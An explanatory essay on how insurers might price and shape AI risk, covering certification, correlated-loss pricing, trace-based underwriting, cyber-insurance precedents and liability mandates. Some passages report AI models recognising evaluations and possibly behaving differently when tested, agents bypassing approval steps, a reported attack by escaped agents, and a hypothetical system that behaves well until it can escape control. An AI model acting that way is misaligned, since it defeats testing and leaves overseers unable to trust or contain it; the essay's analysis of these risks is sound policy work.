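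The security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data are in scope. A certificate for a customer-service chatbot would not help a wholesaler that buys an ordering agent from the same vendor. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

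AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, whose clients paid them for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis that turned out to be inflated. The arrangement is also in tension with AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist's argument to Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, perform car crash tests.

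AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money when certified agents caused claims. This argument is weaker if AIUC bears only a small share of each loss. The company says leading insurers back its policies, so those insurers may bear much of the loss. If so, they have the strongest reason to check the tests, and a buyer could reasonably ask whether they have.

### How an insurer arrives at a price

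An insurance premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's expenses and the cost of holding enough money for bad years. Suppose each insured firm has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so the expected loss is $10,000 per firm. If expenses are $3,000 per policy, the insurer needs $13,000 from each firm before it charges anything for uncertainty.

That last charge depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, total claims typically vary from their average by about $3.1 million (the standard deviation, √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million). If all the firms use one model that either works or fails for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $99.5 million.

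Suppose the insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in 99.5% of years. With independent failures, it needs about $19 million, $9 million more than it expects to pay. With a shared model, it needs the full $1 billion, or $990 million more. If investors require an 8% annual return on that extra money, the cost is $720 per policy in the independent case and $79,200 in the shared case.

| Part of the premium | Independent failures | One shared model |
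|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of capital | $720 | $79,200 |
| Total | $13,720 | $92,200 |

Few firms would pay $92,200 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital would also support its unrelated business, such as storm insurance. Spreading customers across models also helps, but if the firms split evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation of total losses would still be about $57 million. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the most advanced models.

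Not knowing the true probability has a similar effect. Suppose failures are independent, but the insurer thinks the yearly chance of one is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. It still expects to pay $10 million, but the standard deviation rises from $3.1 million to about $5.9 million. Adding customers averages out their individual luck but does not correct a mistaken estimate that applies to all of them.

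### How much more underwriters charge when probabilities are unclear

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked economically trained people, including actuaries, to price insurance as buyers or as insurers when the odds of a loss were ambiguous. When losses were unlikely, both groups were averse to ambiguity, but those acting as insurers were more so. A risk can therefore go uninsured because ambiguity raises the insurer's minimum price more than it raises what the customer will pay.

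In *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes* (1995), Kunreuther, Hogarth and two co-authors asked underwriters to set premiums, before expenses, for hypothetical risks such as earthquake damage. When both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain, the underwriters charged 43% to 77% more than for a risk with the same best estimates but no such uncertainty. On the $10,000 expected loss above, that would add $4,300 to $7,700.

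Part of this surcharge is sensible, since an insurer needs more capital when its estimate is uncertain. The survey does not separate that part from underwriters' dislike of unclear odds. The underwriters surveyed also faced no competitors. In a real market, customers tend to choose the lowest quote, which may come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk. An insurer covering AI failures may therefore charge too little even if underwriters as a group are cautious.

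### Pricing an agent from its features

Insurers usually deal with ambiguity by offering low coverage limits and raising them as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this is too slow for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. By the time an insurer had a few years of claims data, its customers would be using very different systems.

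One proposal would use performance tests in place of some of the missing claims data. The insurer would estimate the expected loss partly from an agent's test scores, then adjust the price for the system's design, safeguards, industry and contribution to correlated losses. The proposal also recommends a standard rating schedule like the one American insurers use for fire protection. Nuclear insurers similarly priced reactors by type and location before they had accident records. Under this schedule, a wholesaler might pay less if its AI agent could only suggest a new producer and a human buyer had to approve the change.

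Some of the evidence for the proposal comes from surveys. In one, almost half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is suggestive at best, but it gives underwriters a reason to inspect controls rather than take them on trust.

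An insurer needs at least some claims data to turn an agent's test score into a price. An agent that passes 92% of its tests fails twice as often as one that passes 96%, but its claims could be the same or ten times as high, depending on which tests it failed. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database, which would help, although competitors may be reluctant to contribute their most useful records.

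They also advise insurers to exclude correlated losses that are currently uninsurable, such as those from failures at the company that supplies the underlying model. One such failure can cause losses for many policyholders at once. But the exclusion could remove the cover the wholesaler most needs, because its agent changed producers after the developer updated the model. The insurer would blame the developer's update, and the wholesaler would blame its own decision to let the agent act without approval.

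The report's 37 authors include employees of AIUC, several insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and not all 37 endorse every claim. The report forecasts that AI cover could reach limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry builds most of this system first.

### Pricing an agent from its behaviour

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose "trace-economic underwriting", which prices insurance for each task using a log of the agent's actions, such as reading a file or changing a database. They argue that an insurer should not set one price per model, because the same model can be harmless when it reads test files and very costly when it moves a bank's money.

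A program sorts the actions in a trace into types and scores each one. The score reflects how widely the action could do damage, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task, and how clearly any loss would be traceable to it. The program then multiplies the result by a measure of irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. From these scores and the customer's circumstances, it calculates the expected claim:

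*L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* is the strength of the evidence that the agent caused the loss, and *ρ* is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the limit, and *E* means the average. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $60,000 loss, *v* is 0.9, the customer keeps no share, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a limit above $50,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $900.

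The premium adds a margin for costs and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Xu and colleagues also show why shared failures need separate treatment. If a common fault occurs with probability *q*, the variance of the average claim is at least *q*(1 − *q*) times the square of the difference between the average claim with and without the fault. If *q* is 1% and every firm loses $1 million when the fault occurs and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation is $99,500 per firm, however many firms the insurer adds.

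Xu and colleagues tested pricing from traces on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, charging everyone who used the same model the same price was off by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from traces reduced the average error to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial users by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would then leave, and the price would rise for those who remained.

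The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the "true" losses came from the same kind of rules that turned traces into prices, not from insurance claims. A method that used the trace was therefore bound to do well. An expert reviewed 300 of the loss labels and accepted 295, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. In a separate test on 5,000 coding traces, the underlying risk score predicted failure only modestly. Given one failed task and one successful one, it would rank the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

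Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the system paused risky actions for review. On the real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same protection but examined 51.3% of tasks. These losses are modelled, though under the same assumptions for both methods.

Better information did not make the simulated insurer safer either. In one set of simulations, premiums covered claims and administrative costs 4.5% of the time without a charge for extreme losses and 79.8% of the time with the highest charge, though fewer customers bought cover at that charge. Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because an insurer needs many comparable traces to estimate a price. The wholesaler's ordering agent might qualify, but a general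 assistant with access to all of the company's systems would not.

### What a test can tell an underwriter

ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 per risk category. If an agent passed all 417 in one category, the underwriter could be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tasks was below about 0.7%. For an agent handling 10,000 conversations a day, that would allow up to about 70 failures daily. The real figure could be much lower because adversarial tests are harder than ordinary work, or higher in ordinary situations that nobody thought to test.

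These results go out of date when the model is updated. Zeltser notes that AIUC runs new technical tests every quarter, and he advises buyers to ask for the latest results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If a developer changes the model three weeks after a test, the insurer may cover about ten weeks of untested behaviour. An insurer could require customers to stay on the tested version until the new one passes. The wholesaler could meet that condition by running its 500 past orders through each new version before letting it place live orders.

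More tests do not help if a model behaves better because it recognises them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and conversations from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act differently. However, an underwriter cannot assume that it will behave the same way when it classifies a situation as real use.

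Signs that a model is being tested matter most for behaviour it can control, such as breaking a rule to finish a task, and less for errors of ability. A model that cannot read a blurred ingredient list will probably misread it with or without those signs. The wholesaler could therefore find most labelling errors by testing the agent on a realistic set of old orders, but might not learn whether it would bypass an approval step when a delivery was late.

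Records of real work avoid much of this problem if they are complete, but James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, points out that agents often leave sparse audit trails and do not always behave the same way twice. Some sellers now monitor agents directly. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to watch every agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

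Insurers that monitor a model still need tests, because a new version has no record of real work at first. An insurer could start with a low coverage limit and require human approval for irreversible actions, then relax both as the record grows. But if the developer updates the model every few weeks, the record may never grow long enough for the insurer to learn much about rare accidents.

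## Whether insurers press AI companies to make systems safer

Insurance can make accidents more or less likely. A policyholder that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard. But the insurer, which does pay, has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful customers less, inspect policyholders or refuse coverage.

### The debate over regulation by insurance

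Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often do the work of regulators. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how likely a harm is and which safety measures are worth having. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that tests cars and rates their safety.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers influence safety much less than this suggests. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, some insurers have underpriced their policies to win market share, while others have helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Anat Lior had already applied the more hopeful view to AI in *Insuring AI* (2021), arguing that insurers could help prevent harm as well as compensate victims.

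Trout tries to work out when each side is right. He reasons that insurance can improve safety only if something already makes companies too careless. They might be too poor to pay for the harm they could cause, racing their rivals, or run by overconfident founders. He expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that injure strangers, and little for accidents that injure a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurer that could gain business if governments required AI companies to buy insurance.

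### The incentives in numbers

Suppose an AI developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, for which it would be liable. A $300 million precaution would halve that chance, cutting expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm. It can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $50 million.

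The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets also make precautions cheaper for a company, because if it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on them would otherwise have gone to victims. Here the discount is only $1.5 million, because there is a 0.5% chance that victims would have taken the $300 million.

An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion could make the precaution worth taking. If it charged only the expected cost of claims, leaving out its own expenses and capital, the precaution would cut the developer's premium from $1 billion to $500 million. If it charged $1 billion whether or not the developer took the precaution, taking it would save the developer nothing, removing even the original $50 million incentive. The developer would not choose to buy either policy, because it would pay at least $500 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million.

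The result is different when the developer can afford to pay for the harm. If the possible harm is $5 billion and halving its chance costs $10 million, an uninsured developer takes the precaution because it saves $25 million in expected losses.

| Insurance | $100 billion harm, $300 million precaution | $5 billion harm, $10 million precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None, or an exclusion applies | Developer saves $50 million and does not act | Developer saves $25 million and acts |
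| Full cover, priced to the precaution | Developer saves $500 million and acts | Developer saves $25 million and acts |
| Full cover at a flat price | Developer saves nothing and does not act | Developer saves nothing and does not act |

An exclusion therefore improves safety only if it replaces badly priced cover for a loss the developer could pay itself. It restores the incentive to prevent the $5 billion harm, which flat-priced cover had removed. For the $100 billion harm, the restored incentive is only $50 million, which is far too small, and victims would share at most $10 billion. If the insurer had been pricing the precaution correctly, an exclusion would remove the developer's reason to prevent the larger harm.

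An insurer can also cover the loss and still give the customer a reason to be careful. If it charged a flat price and set a deductible of more than $2 billion, the developer would still save more than it spent by taking the precaution against the $5 billion harm.

The full $100 billion of cover is hypothetical. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of liability cover in total, and treats that as the limit of what insurers can provide. With $20 billion of perfectly priced cover, the precaution would reduce the premium by $100 million and the developer's own expected loss by $50 million. Together, these savings would cover half the precaution's cost. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer and its insurers together had at least $60 billion at stake.

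### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance is the best available test of these arguments, because cyber insurers also cover a fast-changing technology that they cannot easily inspect. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes its record as a warning. Insurers usually assessed a company's security with a long questionnaire. The answers might show that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, but not whether the company had set it up properly.

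An insurer's security questionnaire can give it a reason not to pay without making the customer's systems more secure, as a 2022 case shows. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer insured by Travelers, had stated on its questionnaire that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, and asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy. The company agreed to the cancellation.

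Because insurers could not measure security well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that spent more on security therefore often paid no less for insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff add that many insurers kept using questionnaires because more thorough inspections might have driven customers to competitors.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual machines. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication common.

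Insurers do seem to have spread this safeguard, but slowly. They had sold cyber cover for about two decades when ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020 and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff also note that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. Neither they nor Trout compares breach numbers at insured companies with those at similar uninsured ones, so it is unclear how much harm the insurers' requirements prevented.

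Trout also argues that crude insurance pricing can help. Cyber insurance is profitable overall, and a premium that rises with a company's size makes risky growth more expensive. An AI developer whose premium rose with its number of users would have a reason to expand more slowly, but it would have no reason to buy the $300 million precaution unless doing so lowered its premium.

Insurers have sometimes made it harder for anyone to learn from a cyberattack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in cybersecurity for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). They found that after a breach, lawyers, often supplied by the insurer, frequently told investigators not to write a final report and restricted what investigators could tell the client's own staff, because they wanted to keep the findings out of court. As a result, an insurer may have no record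 of which safeguards a company had when it was attacked.

Trout accepts this criticism and proposes disclosure laws and no-fault liability for AI catastrophes. If a company has to pay whether or not it was careless, it gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. The history of cyber insurance supports the proposal for disclosure laws. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data because state laws required companies to report those breaches, which gave insurers some figures to work with.

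### The cover that OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although sources disputed the figure. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times that amount. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims, and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer.

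Cover this small can have little effect on a developer's precautions against a catastrophe. In the example above, halving the chance of disaster would reduce expected claims on a $300 million policy by only $1.5 million a year. An insurer might still insist on the precaution before selling the policy, but the developer could go without the policy and lose little.

Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Sellers adds that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

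It is less clear whether Anthropic would be judgment-proof. In 2025 Trout concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might depend on investors' willingness to put in more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer that could spend that much on damages could pay for the $100 billion harm, so the $300 million precaution would be worth taking even without insurance. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and victims might have to compete with its other creditors.

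Trout doubts that money is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and that the race to lead the market matters more. Anthropic warns in its share-offering document that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This gives Trout's view some support, but lawyers try to list every possible risk in such documents, so the warning does not show how often competition has shortened testing.

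Developers may also spend more on safety than their financial interests require. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. An insurer's demands might then add little to what the company would do anyway, or might help its safety staff win an argument about when to launch.

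### Deployers' testing and developers' alignment research

AI exclusions are more likely to influence businesses that use AI than the companies that build the most advanced models. Riedenstein argues that businesses without cover will want stronger safety standards. She cites industry advisers who recommend keeping records of what AI systems do, testing them independently and leaving important decisions to people. She also describes a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel company, is seeking $110 million from Google. The company says it lost $24 million in sales after Google's AI summaries included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it.

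The advice is sensible, but it does not show that businesses follow it. The effect of an exclusion should also depend on how much a business has to lose. The food wholesaler, for example, could spend $15,000 a year checking new recipes to prevent a 2% chance of a $2 million injury. If its insurance covers the injury for the same premium whether or not it checks, the check saves it almost nothing. If an exclusion applies, a wholesaler with $3 million in assets saves $40,000 on average and should pay for the check. A wholesaler with only $500,000 in assets saves $10,000 on average, so it might skip the check, and the injured shopper could recover no more than $500,000.

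Some businesses will respond by using less AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Gregory Allen, 2026), a policy paper, expresses this concern in its title. Less use reduces accidents, but businesses also lose the benefits of systems that make fewer mistakes than people. If an insurer covered the wholesaler on condition that someone checked each new recipe, it could prevent the injury and the wholesaler could keep using the agent.

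Little of this pressure reaches the model's developer, whose standard contract usually caps what it owes a customer at a year's fees. Developers do have a commercial reason to fix errors that customers notice. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of work on reducing invented answers, because businesses will not trust an unreliable model with important tasks. He worries more that developers will do too little research on rare catastrophes, because it does little to attract customers.

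Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, can also help a developer's rivals if the developer publishes a better method or loses staff who know it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that most developers would therefore underinvest in this research even if they expected to pay for all the harm their systems caused. He suggests prizes and government subsidies.

Suppose a research programme costs $300 million and would save each of five developers $100 million in expected liability. Together they would save $500 million, but no developer would pay for the programme alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. An insurer that covered all five could profit from the research if it could keep enough of the savings before lowering its premiums. This is an important reason Trout wants a single specialised insurer for the leading developers, although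 competition normally benefits insurance customers.

Even that insurer would have limited interest in long-term research. Liability policies usually run for a year, and a method that made models safer in 2031 would not reduce claims in 2027. Trout concedes that insurers would not fund speculative ways of building AI unrelated to their customers' current products. He expects them to support more immediate work, such as controlling agents that people cannot fully trust and testing models for dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe insurer could therefore improve the tests a developer runs before a launch but do little for research on aligning far more capable systems.

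### Requiring developers to insure

Insurers have a financial interest only in harms that somebody has to pay for, so an insurer that expected no claims would have no reason to inspect developers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that compulsory insurance would do little if developers were not liable for the harm they caused.

In an abstract posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette, the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance. He warns that if companies were strictly liable for every AI injury, customers would pay for the same injury twice, through their health premiums and through higher prices. They would be worse off unless the rule prevented enough harm to justify the extra cost.

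This objection is strong for the shopper's week in hospital, because her health insurer may have paid for part of it. Health insurers can sometimes recover such payments from the company at fault, which reduces the duplication. The objection is much weaker for catastrophes, because ordinary policies often exclude or limit such losses and the possible safety benefit is much larger. In the earlier example, making the developer face the full cost of the $100 billion harm would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year.

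Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that compulsory insurance can work. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for producers to escape environmental liability through bankruptcy. Environmental outcomes improved across the industry, as small producers with poor records left and production shifted to larger companies. A similar rule for AI might also favour the largest developers, which could leave fewer careless companies but also fewer competitors.

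*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares compulsory insurance with a popular alternative, in which the government licenses private auditors and developers choose among them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five auditors. Weil argues that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business will be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims that result if it is too lenient.

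Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess the models and charge more for those that were hard to evaluate. They would reassess after a new training run or a jump in capabilities. Weil calls the extra charge a tax on "opacity and misalignment", because a developer could reduce it by being more transparent and testing more thoroughly.

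Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance is the best reply. Developers would choose their insurers too, and could favour those that asked fewer questions. A lenient insurer eventually loses money on frequent harms, but it could collect premiums for decades before a rare catastrophe exposed its mistake. Weil concedes that the most extreme disasters would bankrupt insurers, so they would have no more at stake in them than paid auditors. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of those disasters.

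Weil also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and monitoring, would reduce the chance of extreme disasters. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, where weakened safeguards and poor containment caused a loss that an insurer could have covered. His argument is convincing for models that misbehave in small ways before causing a disaster. But his earlier essay described a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. An insurer would receive no small claims from such a system, and might even charge its developer less because of its clean record.

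Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses to address the risk of disasters too large to insure. If ten near misses are likely for every $100 billion catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each would make the developer face the full expected cost. If only five are likely, the charge would have to be $20 billion, which the developer in the example could not pay because it owns only $10 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how close an incident came to disaster, and juries are already prone to judge risks with hindsight.

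Trout proposes a narrower mandate, covering only a few leading developers and the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks a broad requirement would do less good because a private market is already emerging for smaller AI losses. His proposal targets the harms that uninsured developers have the weakest incentives to prevent, but insurers would have to price the risks they know least about. Weil's proposal is easier to introduce because it starts with losses that insurers can already cover.

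The two also differ over when the insurance should start paying. According to Trout, Weil would prefer that it pay only after a developer had exhausted its own assets. This would preserve the $25 million incentive in the second example even if the insurer charged a flat price, because the developer would still pay for the whole $5 billion harm itself. But a developer could go bankrupt before its insurer paid anything.

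### Captives, mutuals and public backstops

Trout says Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. He would not let a developer meet his proposed insurance mandate with a captive that it alone owned. If a developer worth $10 billion funded its own captive, victims could still collect only $10 billion, and a premium discount for good behaviour would only move money within the corporate group. The captive's staff would also struggle to stop a launch that the parent company wanted.

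Captive insurers are less objectionable if they must hold enough separate money to pay claims. Some economists think requiring companies to hold assets works better than requiring insurance when precautions mainly make accidents less likely rather than smaller. The $300 million precaution is one of these. But few start-ups could set aside tens of billions of dollars, and a captive would not help pay for research that also benefited rivals.

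Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. He and two founders of AIUC set out the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. America's nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Their mutual insurer requires them to join an industry inspection body and uses its findings to set premiums. But Trout acknowledges that the federal regulator's power to revoke a licence is also important.

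Another proposal would make each leading developer liable for part of the damage if one of them caused a catastrophe it could not pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would increase the money available to victims and give developers a reason to watch one another. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have.

Suppose five developers each have $10 billion and share liability for the $100 billion harm. The precaution would then save the group $250 million, which is still less than its $300 million cost. With another $20 billion of correctly priced outside insurance, the group would save $350 million and the precaution would be worth taking. But the developer paying for it would save only $150 million itself, so the other four would have to contribute or threaten to charge it more. A mutual would let them do either.

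Shared liability can also encourage companies to conceal one another's failures. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing details about both began to emerge. Trout reports that the two sides settled under pressure from other nuclear companies. AI developers in a mutual insurer might similarly keep an incident quiet to protect the industry's reputation, unless the law required them to report it.

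The mutual insurer could also run into trouble with competition law, since rivals would be agreeing on how to develop their products. Trout says the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but does not permit boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If developers refused to form a mutual, he would have the government require catastrophe cover and push insurers to form a joint company to provide it.

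Private insurers could still cover losses only up to a limit. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federally backed reinsurance for extreme ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in capital that insurers do not have, and investors could demand tougher safety standards before buying them.

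A public backstop would help victims, but its effect on safety depends on what the government charges for it. Suppose private insurers cover the first $20 billion of the $100 billion harm and the government covers the other $80 billion for free. Even if the private insurers' premiums fully reflect the precaution, it saves the developer only $100 million, so the developer does not take it. If the government also charges for the expected cost of its share, as Trout has proposed, the precaution saves another $400 million and becomes worthwhile. To set that charge, the government would have to judge how dangerous each developer's systems were, a task Weil wants to leave to insurers.
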